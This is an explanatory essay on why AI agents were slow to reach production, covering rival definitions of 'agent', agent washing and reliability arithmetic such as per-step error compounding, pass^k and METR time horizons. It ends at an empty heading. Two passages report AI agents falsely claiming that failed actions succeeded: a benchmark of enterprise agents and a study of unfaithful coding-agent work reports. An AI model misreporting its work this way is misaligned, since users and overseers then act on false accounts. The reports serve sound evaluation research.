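# Why AI Agents Have Been Slow to Reach Production: Unclear Definitions and the Reliability Gap

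## What an AI agent does, and when it counts as deployed

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, the program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, uses tools in a loop to reach a goal. The tools are ordinary software, such as a search engine, a customer database, or a program that runs code or sends payments. A chatbot can explain a shop's refund policy, but an agent can also look up the order and send the money back. This definition is close to the one that the software developer Simon Willison settled on in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (Willison, 2025), though many people still use the word for something else.

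For several years the industry talked about agents far more than anyone used them, and many agents that worked in demonstrations were never put into regular use. One common explanation is that nobody agreed on what an agent was, so buyers, builders and researchers were often discussing different things. The other is that agents were not reliable enough to do real tasks unsupervised. To judge either explanation, it helps to know what an agent does when it runs and what changes when people start to depend on it.

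### One refund request

In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) describe a customer who wants to return a $54.04 water bottle to a simulated online shop. Suppose the shop's support desk, like the one Mohammadi (2026) built for a different experiment in *trajectory-judge*, has seven tools and a written refund procedure.

Around the model sits a layer of ordinary software, the scaffold. It starts by sending the model one long text: the shop's instructions, a description of each tool, and the customer's message. The model cannot open a database itself. It can only produce more text, and one thing it can produce is a tool call, a short structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. The scaffold recognises the tool call, runs the matching software, adds the result to the end of the text and sends everything back to the model, which then produces its next output. In Mohammadi's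 procedure a refund takes six steps:

1. The model asks for the customer's account, to verify who is writing.
2. It asks for the order. The scaffold returns the item and the price.
3. It asks for the shop's policy on that item.
4. It asks the eligibility tool whether the order qualifies. If a restocking fee applies, the authorised amount will be lower than the price.
5. It asks the payment tool to refund the authorised amount, or passes the case to a member of staff if the order does not qualify.
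6. It writes to the customer.

The loop needs a stopping condition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* gives several: the model returns a message with no tool call, calls a tool that marks the final output, hits an error, or reaches a maximum number of turns. Without a turn limit, a stuck agent could keep looking up the same order indefinitely.

The growing text also serves as the agent's working memory, so the model can refer back to the price in step 2 when it reaches step 5. But a wrong order number in step 2 also stays in the text, and every later step may build on it.

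A programmer could handle the same request without giving the model this much freedom. The code would always look up the order, check eligibility and issue the refund, and the model would only sort the incoming messages and draft the reply. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* calls a system like this, in which programmers fix the order of steps in advance, a workflow, and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model chooses the next step. A workflow is more predictable, but it works badly when a customer asks for a refund and then mentions that the address on two other orders is wrong, unless a programmer has written a branch for that case.

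### Where the run can go wrong

The first danger is that the agent misreads the request. The water-bottle customer in τ-bench wants to return the bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, and the customer prefers whichever saves more money. The agent should choose the return, which saves $54.04, while the exchange saves $41.64. If it starts with the exchange, it uses up the order's one change and can no longer make the return. Yao and colleagues saw agents fail in similar ways. In one case, a customer wanted the address corrected on all their orders, and the agent stopped after checking one.

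The agent can also pick the wrong tool or skip a step. In one of the faults that Mohammadi studied, the agent fetches the order a second time when it should be reading the policy. In another, it issues a refund without checking eligibility. Mohammadi's payment tool allows this because a real payment system would too. Programmers can build some rules into the tools, so that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. Other rules appear only in the instructions, and whether the agent follows them depends on the model.

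An agent can also call the right tool with the wrong inputs, such as refunding the full price when a restocking fee applies. Yao and colleagues sorted 36 failures in the τ-bench shop by an agent running on GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024. They attributed 55% to wrong inputs in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, 25% to wrong decisions and 19% to requests only partly finished. Models have improved a great deal since, so the percentages are out of date, but the categories still apply.

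Finally, an agent can report that an action succeeded when it failed. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models in simulated company systems that mostly refused every change and told the agent so. In one task, a user asks the agent to add a note to a patient's support ticket and tell the clinic that the record is up to date. The software refuses the note, so the agent should tell the clinic that the update failed, but some agents said it had gone through. Agents made false claims about actions or records in 290 of the 2,304 runs that produced an answer, about one in eight, and every model did so at least once. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents into misconduct, so the results don't show how often this happens in ordinary office work, but they do show that models from late 2026 still make such claims.

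Programmers encounter this too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the search page still requested 100 results at a time, so the new default didn't apply.

Mohammadi planted six types of fault in otherwise correct runs, and four of them left the final reply to the customer unchanged. A refund paid without the eligibility check produces the same polite message as one paid properly, so a manager who reads only the messages will find nothing wrong. Planted faults cannot show what agents get wrong on their own, so Mohammadi also had a small open model handle 60 customer requests. The automatic checker found failures in thirteen, all because the agent stopped too early. These included all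 ten requests about orders that the shop had already refunded, where the procedure required the agent to hand the case to staff. The checker could not detect the use of wrong tools or invented promises, so the actual number of failures could be higher.

### Prototype, pilot and production

A prototype is a system that its builders have shown to work on chosen examples. In a pilot, a limited group of real users tries it. A system is in production once people rely on it for regular work. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, gave survey respondents a similar description of production: "Fully deployed and used by target end-users in a live operational environment." They use "deployed" more loosely elsewhere, for pilots as well as production systems. Of the 20 systems whose teams they interviewed, 14 were in production and 6 were still pilots. Comparing counts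 of deployed agents therefore requires checking which stages each count includes.

The model may be identical at all three stages, but the conditions around it differ. In a prototype the builder picks the requests, and a demonstration of the refund agent needs only one, for a full-price refund within the time limit from the right customer. Even Mohammadi's simplified support desk also has to handle restocking fees, expired time limits, non-returnable items, orders that belong to another customer and orders that the shop has already refunded. Real customers will add cases that no designer thought of.

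Production also means repetition. A demonstration has to work once, and the builder can quietly run it again if it fails. If a shop handles 1,000 refund requests a day and its agent gets 98% of them right, it makes 20 mistakes a day, every day. (Errors also build up within a single long task, which takes some arithmetic to see properly.)

A deployed agent also works with live data, whereas a prototype often runs on a clean copy of the database. A payment service may time out, or a software update may change the format of a date, and the agent has to respond sensibly and keep working. Its mistakes can move real money, and as Yao and colleagues point out, an agent serving a real customer gets only one chance.

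The last change, probably the easiest to overlook, is the loss of close supervision. While building a prototype, the programmer watches each tool call on the screen and notices when the agent skips the eligibility check. Nobody does this for 1,000 requests a day, so faults that don't change the reply, harmless while someone was watching, can continue for weeks.

### Accuracy, reliability and the human in the loop

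An agent's accuracy is the share of tasks it completes correctly, averaged over tasks and runs. Most published tests report this number, but it leaves out much that a company would want to know.

A shop could have two refund agents that are each 90% accurate. The first gets every order with a restocking fee wrong, which is a tenth of all orders, and gets the rest right. The second fails on a random tenth. The shop can use the first agent right away by sending restocking-fee orders to a person. With the second, any refund might be wrong, so somebody has to check them all, and the agent may not save much work.

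Reliability is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, as distinct from its average score. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes these four parts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is whether the same request gets the same result each time. Robustness is whether the agent copes when conditions change slightly, for example when one customer writes "cancel my subscription" and another writes "end my plan". Predictability is whether people can tell which cases to check. If an agent reports 80% confidence, for example, it should be right about 80% of the time. Safety, in the narrow sense used here, concerns how bad the failures are. Deleting a customer's account is worse than formatting a reply badly, even though each counts as one failed task.

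Rabanser and colleagues argue that these properties do not follow automatically from capability. A modest agent can be more dependable within a narrow job than a very capable but erratic one. On their measure of consistency, however, an agent that fails the same task every time scores as well as one that always succeeds. An agent that turned down every refund request would be consistent but useless, so a buyer needs measures of both capability and reliability.

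The usual remedy for an unreliable agent is to put a human in the loop: a person checks or approves the agent's work before it takes effect. OpenAI recommends this when an agent has failed repeatedly, and when an action is sensitive or hard to undo, such as a large refund, at least until people have more confidence in the agent. In the refund case, the agent would do steps 1 to 4 alone and a member of staff would approve step 5. Pan and colleagues found that people often make the final check on agents in live use, and that deployed agents typically take fewer steps than prototypes before a person intervenes.

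An agent can be in production by any reasonable definition, with thousands of customers relying on it, even if a person must approve every refund. Its success is good evidence that the agent works with that approval step, but much weaker evidence that the shop could remove the person.

### Slow at what, and until when

At the end of 2024, the complaint that agents had not arrived was easy to defend. In *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, Willison (2024) wrote on 31 December that agents still felt perpetually "coming soon". The same passage contains a version of both explanations, unclear definitions and poor reliability. Willison complained that the word "agent" had no single accepted meaning, and also wrote that models were gullible. They believed whatever they read, which is a serious fault in anything that makes decisions for its user.

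A year later, in *2025*, the next of these annual reviews, Willison (2025) said an earlier prediction that agents would not happen that year was half right. An assistant that does anything its owner asks had not appeared, but agents that write code and agents that search for information had, and Willison called them extraordinarily useful. As of late 2026, coding agents have large user bases, and so do personal agents, which handle errands such as email and shopping. Sadon and colleagues opened their October 2026 paper by describing agents as widely used in companies.

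So we can test the claim that agents have been slow to reach production only after specifying a date, a kind of agent and a degree of independence. The claim was a fair description of most agents in December 2024, but it is out of date for coding agents in December 2026. It is less obvious whether it holds for an agent that issues refunds with nobody checking, and most of the disagreement is about systems like that.

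Comparing definitions can show whether people were counting the same thing, and arithmetic can show how small error rates grow over long tasks. Controlled tests can measure failures, though only on tasks that researchers chose. Interviews and surveys record what companies do and what they believe is holding them back. Reports of individual failures show that a kind of failure can happen, but not how often. Given these limits, the best chance of telling the two explanations apart is to compare fields where agents spread early with fields where they did not.

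## The competing definitions of "agent"

Researchers were complaining about the word "agent" long before chatbots. In 1994, the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge reported a remark by Carl Hewitt, another researcher in the field, that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed people who worked on agents, just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed other AI researchers. Willison reprints the passage in *19 posts tagged “agent-definitions”*, a public collection of attempts to define the word.

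Wooldridge was unsure how much the disagreement over terminology mattered. It hardly mattered if plenty of people were building useful applications, but "agent" might also become a "noise" term, which people would misuse until it confused the whole research community. It is similarly unclear whether the confusion over AI agents today is just a nuisance or has held the technology back.

In October 2024 Willison asked people on Twitter to define "agent" in a single tweet. He collected 211 answers and had Gemini, Google's language model, sort them into 13 groups, which he posted online as *agents.md*. Both numbers overstate the disagreement. The file he gave Gemini included his own follow-up questions and a reply containing only another user's name. Some of the 13 groups consist of jokes (one person defined an agent as "perfect for impressing venture capitalists") or of doubts that any definition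 exists.

Most serious answers define an agent as software that does some combination of using tools, working through many steps, acting for somebody, and deciding for itself what to do next. Harrison Chase, founder of the agent-software company LangChain, considered an application more agentic the more the model controls its next step. In another reply, software is agentic when you trust its output enough to act on it without review. That definition would exclude a refund agent that needs a manager's approval for every payment.

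### Five meanings in use

The broadest definition comes from a textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth: "An agent is something that acts in an environment; it does something." Their examples include worms, thermostats and countries. This definition suits a general theory of action, but it doesn't help in counting deployments because almost any working software qualifies.

OpenAI defines an agent by what it does for the user. In January 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, described agents as "AI systems that can do work for you independently" while launching Operator, a system that controls a web browser and that OpenAI called its first agent. That October, as Willison (2025) noted, the company's press pack called an agent "a system that can do work independently on behalf of the user". Neither definition makes clear how much independence is enough. Operator frequently stopped to ask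 for confirmation, and OpenAI's demonstrators took over to type in credit card details. OpenAI also uses the word for a programmers' toolkit and a ChatGPT feature that operates a browser, and Willison called the company the biggest single source of confusion he knew of.

Anthropic usually defines an agent by how it works. At a company workshop in May 2025, Hannah Moran of Anthropic said, "Agents are models using tools in a loop". Willison added "to achieve a goal", because the loop has to stop somewhere. He considered requiring that a user set the goal, but decided against it, since one model can now set goals for another. A programmer can check whether a system meets this definition by reading its code, but a system can meet it and still fail every task.

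Some of Anthropic's customers used "agent" for fully autonomous systems that run for long periods, while others used it for workflows, which follow a script. Anthropic therefore calls both kinds "agentic systems", so a vendor can correctly describe a product as "agentic" even if it contains workflows but no agents.

The most demanding definition treats an agent as a digital employee. Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI, used it in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Karpathy said people should think of an agent "almost like an employee or an intern", and asked when Patel would give work to one instead of to his own staff. Willison finds this meaning depressingly common among non-technical businesspeople and likes it least, partly because software can't be accountable for its mistakes.

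### Six systems, five answers

Suppose an insurer's claims pipeline runs in a fixed order. A model extracts the details from each form, then ordinary code checks the policy and pays small claims. Here is how this pipeline compares with five other systems under each definition.

| System | Acts in an environment | Works independently for a user | Model using tools in a loop | "Agentic system", including workflows | Digital employee |
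|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Arguably | No | No | No |
| Chatbot with search | Yes | Arguably | Only if the model directs the searches | Depends on the design | No |
| Fixed insurance-claims pipeline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, if it needs few approvals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shopping agent | Yes | Yes, if it needs few approvals | Yes | Yes | No |
| Digital employee | Yes | Yes | Probably | Probably | Yes |

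All six systems are agents under Poole and Mackworth's definition, but only one is under Karpathy's, and he said in October 2025 that such a system did not yet exist.

The chatbot is hard to classify because users can't see whether it runs in a loop. It does if the model calls a search tool and uses the results to make another search, but not if the software runs one search for every question and pastes the results into the model's prompt.

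The claims pipeline is harder to classify. It pays claims without human oversight, so in one sense it is more independent than a coding agent. Willison noted that at the end of 2025 most coding agents still asked for permission by default before almost every action. Yet only the coding agent meets the tool-loop definition. Two insurers with identical software could therefore honestly give opposite answers to a survey question about whether they use agents.

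Researchers and governments have mostly worked around the lack of an agreed definition. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of systems available at the end of 2024, noted that no definition was widely accepted and declined to propose one. The next edition, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), has detailed rules for inclusion instead. A system must show a combination of agent-like properties "to some significant degree" and pass a test of importance, for example by having a developer that belongs to a body such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. These rules make sense for a catalogue of influential products, but the number of entries does not measure how many agents are in use.

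The US standards agency NIST describes agents in terms close to OpenAI's. The web page for its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes them only as "capable of autonomous actions" and working on behalf of users. When NIST asked for comments on agent security in early 2026, Anthropic (2026) began its reply by explaining what it meant by "agent". The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines an "AI system" partly by its level of autonomy but does not define an agent separately.

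### Willison's changing verdict

At the end of 2024 and again at the end of 2025, Willison publicly judged whether agents had arrived. He changed his definition of "agent" in between, so his verdicts are a useful test of how much the answer depends on the definition.

In his December 2024 review, Willison described two main camps. One thought of an agent as something that acts on your behalf, like a travel agent, and the other as a model with tools that it can run in a loop. He applied the heading "'Agents' still haven't really happened yet" to both kinds of agent.

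Ten days later, Willison separated them in *My AI/LLM predictions for the next 1, 3 and 6 years* (2025). He predicted that agents, in the travel-agent sense, would "fail to happen, again". He wrote that models were too unreliable, and above all too gullible, to spend a user's money. He made an exception for coding and research assistants, which he said already worked. ChatGPT's Code Interpreter, released in early 2023, could write a program, run it, read the error messages and try again. Google's Deep Research had planned a search for large pelican roosts on the west coast of North America, consulted dozens of websites and written him a report with citations.

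In September 2025 he adopted the tool-loop definition, writing that he had begun using "agent" in conversation without feeling the need to define it or roll his eyes. In December he graded his prediction half right, because agents in this sense were "here" but the do-anything assistant was not.

That grade is harsher than the January text deserves. In his December review, Willison recalled predicting simply that agents would not happen, but he had exempted coding and search agents, the two kinds that broke through. He did underestimate the scale of their success. Anthropic released Claude Code, a coding agent that runs in the command line, in February 2025. By 2 December the company credited it with $1 billion in run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a year), and Willison wrote that he had expected nothing close to that. A few days into 2026, in *Oxide and Friends Predictions 2026,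 today at 4pm PT*, he said he had done "very badly", though he was grading all his forecasts together.

Holding each definition fixed separates the two kinds of change:

| Had agents arrived? | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| An assistant that acts for you in the world | No | No |
| A model running tools in a loop | Yes, for code and research | Yes, and on a much larger scale |

The headline changed from "haven't really happened" to "here" because Willison moved from the first meaning of "agent" towards the second, not because the answer under either meaning changed from no to yes.

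The technology did change a great deal within the second row. Companies had trained models to reason through a problem before answering, which made them much better at planning a series of tool calls and recovering from errors. Willison cites estimates by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, of the length of software task that a model completes half the time. The best models of 2024 managed tasks that take a person less than 30 minutes, and by the end of 2025 the figure was nearly five hours. No redefinition could have produced that. (The first row has moved since then too, with the spread of personal agents in 2026.)

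### Karpathy's decade

Karpathy told Patel that people should talk about the decade of agents, not the year of agents. Willison, who had just accepted 2025 as the year of agents, noticed that Karpathy meant something different by "agent". Willison agreed that human replacements that learn on the job were not coming in 2025, but said that coding agents that run tools in a loop had already arrived.

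Karpathy's reasons applied specifically to agents in the sense of employees. He thought that you can't tell an agent something and expect it to remember later, as you could with an intern. He also thought that agents lacked intelligence and could not operate a computer well enough or handle enough kinds of input besides text. He gave much less support for the figure of ten years. When Patel asked why a decade and not one year or fifty, Karpathy cited about 15 years of watching predictions in the field and said the problems were difficult but solvable, so a decade felt right on average.

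Karpathy changed his mind about coding agents within months. In October 2025 he called them "extremely impressive" and said he used them daily, but that they had been no net help on his project nanochat. He said they were good at boilerplate but kept misreading nanochat's code because it departed from the usual ways of doing things. By January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*, he thought agents had crossed a "threshold of coherence" in December. Willison (2026) quoted his February summary: "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In March, Ma (2026) reported in *OpenAI cofounder says he hasn’t written a line of code in months* that Karpathy had stopped writing code by hand altogether.

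This time the main change was in the technology. Karpathy judged the same kind of coding tool in October and in February, and reported a sharp improvement. But "work" is nearly as ambiguous as "agent". Claude Code was earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year before the improvement Karpathy described, so many programmers evidently thought coding agents already worked well enough. Karpathy seems to have meant that they could now complete large, unusual tasks without straying from the goal.

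The Decoder called this a dramatic reversal, which is fair for coding but too strong if it includes the ten-year estimate. An agent that writes excellent code may still be unable to learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Still, the estimate was based on intuition, and such a large jump within two months of the interview is some reason to think ten years is too long.

Other verdicts on 2025 divide in much the same way. Marcus, in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud*, expected agents to shop, book travel, keep track of a user's finances and eventually do any mental work that you might ask of a person. Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, discussed Altman's forecast that the first agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Both critics were judging something far more ambitious than a tool loop, which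 was fair because the industry had advertised it. The Information reported that executives at OpenAI and Salesforce had talked about the year of agents in a way that suggested fully autonomous AI would soon take over people's jobs.

### Agent washing

Some companies had a commercial reason to keep the definition vague. In June 2025, the technology advisory firm Gartner (2025) accused many vendors of "agent washing", which meant rebranding chatbots, AI assistants and robotic process automation (software that repeats fixed steps on a computer) as agents without adding substantial agentic abilities. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did.

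Gartner's estimate of 130 real vendors depends on how it defines an agent, and Gartner gave no test in its announcement for telling a real vendor from a fake one. Many of the relabelled products could meet OpenAI's definition, because a script that processes invoices overnight works independently on behalf of a user.

At a conference in May 2026, Gartner (2026) warned that sellers of supply chain planning software were still relabelling conventional automation as agentic. Its analyst Jan Snoeckx told the audience that most of the new features made the software easier to use but did little to change how companies made planning decisions. Snoeckx said a truly autonomous system would have to draw up the plans, choose the best one and carry it out with no human involved.

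Unclear definitions distort forecasts as much as they distort vendor counts. In June 2025 Gartner predicted that 33% of business software applications would include "agentic AI" by 2028, up from less than 1% in 2024. In August Gartner (2025) predicted that 40% would have "task-specific AI agents" by the end of 2026, up from less than 5%. The second forecast is higher, for a date at least a year earlier. It seems more likely that the two phrases cover different products than that Gartner became much more optimistic in two months. In August Gartner also expected nearly all business applications to have AI assistants by the end of 2025, so a reader who counts assistants as agents would put the share with agents close to 100% instead of under 5%.

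People who share a definition can still struggle to count agents. In Anthropic's research tool of mid-2025, a lead agent started three to five others for a single request, and the whole system could count as one agent or as many as six. In May 2026 Willison added to his collection a remark by Boris Mann that saying "11 AI agents" means about as much as saying "11 spreadsheets" or "11 browser tabs".

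### Did the confusion delay anything?

A vague word like "agent" could delay a real project. Suppose a shop asks three suppliers for a refund agent. One offers a chatbot that explains the refund policy, another a workflow that handles standard returns, and the third a model with access to the payment system. If the shop buys the chatbot and discovers after six months that it can't send money, it has lost six months and a good part of the budget. If it buys the third system when the workflow would have been enough, it may get stuck too, because that system is more expensive and can fail in more ways, with no added benefit.

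Gartner analyst Anushree Verma said in June 2025 that most agent projects were early experiments driven by hype and often misapplied, and that hype could hide the real cost of deployment and stall projects before production. Verma added that many uses sold as agentic did not need an agent. At the May 2026 conference, Snoeckx linked agent washing to misdirected investment and long-term dependence on the wrong supplier. These are informed opinions from people who talk to many buyers, but neither announcement gives a count of delayed projects or describes one in detail.

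The closest thing to data is a survey of marketing technology leaders that Gartner (2025) published in October. Of those with agents in pilots or production, 45% said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance. Some of these buyers may have paid for a relabelled chatbot, while others may have bought a real agent that made too many mistakes. Half of the leaders said their organisations lacked the technical readiness for agents, so some may have connected a decent agent to bad data. The survey doesn't distinguish these cases, so its results fit the reliability explanation as well as they fit the one about unclear definitions.

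Gartner also predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Confusion about what an agent is could contribute to unclear business value, but Gartner did not list it as a separate cause.

The timing makes it harder to argue that vagueness was a major obstacle. Claude Code came out seven months before Willison felt able to use the word "agent" without explaining it, and OpenAI was still using its loose definition in October 2025. Programmers adopted coding agents anyway. A programmer can try one on a real bug in an afternoon and see whether the fix works, whatever the product is called. Wooldridge's relaxed 1994 view fits this case well.

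Willison reached the same conclusion, though few people had complained more about the word "agent". In January 2025 he expected people to lose a lot of money on "poorly defined dreams", but he was "confident that reliability is the reason" agents had not taken off.

Builders have also largely stopped arguing over the definition. When the French company Mistral released its tools for building agents in May 2025, it described agents as autonomous systems that plan, use tools and take actions towards goals. Willison found that in practice this meant a set of instructions and a bundle of tools running in a loop. In November, in *111 posts tagged “ai-agents”*, he agreed with the programmer Thomas Ptacek that such a loop is easy to build, and called it the new "hello world" of AI engineering, after the trivial first program that beginners write. Builders who can make a basic agent as a first exercise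 are not waiting for an agreed definition.

The agreement came late, though. In December 2024, when agents were most obviously behind schedule, some builders still defined an agent as a set of instructions bundled with tools, with no mention of a loop. Many of the executives who approve the budgets don't share the agreed definition, and Willison still advises asking non-technical people what they mean by "agent". Vagueness probably delayed purchases by companies that could not easily test what they were buying, if it delayed anything. No one knows how many such purchases went wrong, and nothing in Gartner's figures or Willison's account suggests that they explain most of the wait.

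The builders' definition would not have been enough to write a good contract either. A refund agent that pays up to $50 by itself and one that needs approval for every payment are both models using tools in a loop. The shop would still have to specify which actions the agent may take alone, who approves the rest, and how many wrong refunds the shop will tolerate.

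## The arithmetic of reliability

An honest demonstration of an agent on a real task can still give the audience a badly wrong idea of how the agent will perform in daily use. Some of the reasons are simple probability and apply under any definition of "agent".

Suppose an agent gets each step of a task right with probability p, independently of the other steps. If any mistake ruins the task, the agent completes a task of n steps with probability p^n. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would complete a 20-step task only about 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36).

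| Success per step | 6 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 74% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 94% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 90% |

An agent that completes the 20-step task 36% of the time can still look excellent in a demonstration. If the builder runs the task five times, there is an 89% chance that at least one run succeeds, and the builder can show only that run. The builder can also choose a shorter task. The same agent succeeds 74% of the time on a six-step task, the length of the refund procedure described earlier.

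### Errors that the agent repairs

The formula p^n underestimates an agent's success rate because many errors aren't fatal. An agent that mistypes an order number may get an error message and try again. If it corrects a share r of its errors, its chance of getting past each step rises from p to p + (1 − p)r. With p at 95% and r at 80%, that chance is 99%, which raises the success rate on a 20-step task from about 36% to about 82%, even though the agent makes as many mistakes as before.

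An r of 80% is achievable for some kinds of error. In *ReliabilityBench*, Gupta (2025) deliberately broke some of the agents' tools, for example by making them time out or refuse further requests. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (81%), and a more elaborate one, which reflected on its failures before trying again, recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). The models are now old, so current agents may do better. But r could be far lower for mistakes that don't produce an error message as a timeout does, such as a refund for the wrong amount, which looks like a success to the agent that issued it.

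The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. An agent that has understood the customer's request has avoided one of the most likely errors, so its later steps may be more reliable than average. But the text it works from keeps growing, and it may lose track of an early detail. Recovery isn't independent of the original error either, since an agent that misread the refund policy may well misread it again when it checks its work.

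Errors also cluster in particular tasks, which makes p^n too pessimistic. Suppose an agent never fails a step on half its tasks and gets 90% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 95% per step, but it completes 56% of 20-step tasks instead of the 36% that p^n gives.

### One success in five, or five out of five

Researchers use two measures of an agent's success over repeated attempts at the same task. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability q, pass@k is 1 − (1 − q)^k and pass^k is q^k. A test averages these figures over its tasks.

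Two agents with the same accuracy can get very different scores:

| Agent | Accuracy | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same six tasks in ten | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 99% | 8% |

A programmer with a good automatic test should prefer the second agent, because they can run it five times and keep a version that passes. A shop can't issue five refunds and keep the best one, so pass^k is closer to the measure it needs. Rabanser and colleagues propose a measure of consistency that averages (2q − 1)² over tasks. Given enough runs, the first agent scores 1 and the second 0.04.

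As Gupta notes, raising accuracy to the power k gives the right pass^k only if the runs are independent. For the first agent, this calculation would give 8%, but the true figure is 60%.

Real agents fall between the two. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running on GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent solves each task in the mixed third half the time, its pass^5 is about 34% and its pass@5 about 66%. An agent with an even chance on every task would score about 3% and 97%.

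More of METR's data shows the same tendency. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that repeated runs of the same task either all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent (cited in Zhao, 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). If a company can recognise in advance which tasks an agent always fails, it can give them to a person, as with the restocking-fee orders described earlier.

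### Half-lives

METR sums up an agent's ability as a time horizon. It estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert, has the agent attempt the tasks, and fits a curve showing how success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve puts the agent's success rate at 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human expert two hours. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

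Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford, suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that the curve has this shape because an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in minutes of human work. Statisticians call this a constant hazard rate. It gives the same p^n formula, with n counting minutes instead of steps. Ord thought the cause might be similar too, since long tasks contain many subtasks and failing any of them fails the whole task.

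An agent's 50% horizon, T, would then be its half-life. It would complete a task of length t with probability 0.5^(t/T), so doubling the length would square the success rate. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work would have a 25% chance of finishing two days' work.

The longest task that an agent can complete with probability q is T × ln q / ln 0.5. For an agent with an eight-hour horizon, this gives:

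| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Longest task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | about 1/3 | 2 hours 35 minutes |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 1 hour 13 minutes |
| 99% | about 1/69 | 7 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 1/693 | 42 seconds |

So an agent that can complete a full day's work half the time would be 99% reliable only on jobs of about seven minutes. If half-lives double every seven months, as METR found in 2025, the 99% horizon trails the 50% horizon by about four years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which would shorten the lag to about two years. In either case, people would see impressive demonstrations well before they could buy a dependable product.

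### How well the model fits

Ord showed that the constant-hazard curve fitted METR's early data about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number instead of two. Under the constant-hazard curve, the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough, given the noise in the data.

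Other comparisons fit the constant-hazard model less well. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard implies a factor of about three. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, lists GPT-5's horizons as 25 minutes at 80% and 2 hours 17 minutes at 50%, a factor of about five and a half. In February 2026 METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizons at about 14 and a half hours at 50% but only about an hour at 80%. In each case the agent did worse on short tasks than its half-life would suggest.

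That month Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis had fitted a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall with time, and the hazard appeared to fall for every model. The curve's exponent, which would be 1 if the hazard were constant, was about 0.6 for most agents. A value of 0.6 makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon, which is closer to the GPT-5 figure. It also cuts the 99% horizon of our eight-hour agent from seven minutes to about 25 seconds.

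METR's curve fits the same data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. Ord concluded that horizons at 99%, a level that much useful work requires, are "deeply uncertain".

Zhao raised the more basic problem that these curves can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half a 50% risk. In the first hour, 30% of runs fail. Most of the surviving runs are on the safer tasks, so only 24% of them fail in the second hour, and 19% of those still going fail in the third. The risk seems to fall even though no task has become safer. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

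Repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two effects. Zhao used them and found no evidence that the hazard falls within a task. The hazard seemed to rise for five leading models in METR's older data, but that result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. In practice, if risk builds up during a task, it helps to split the work into short pieces and check each one, and builders of deployed agents do often limit the number of steps. If some tasks are just harder than others, it helps more to keep those away from the agent.

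### What the horizons leave out

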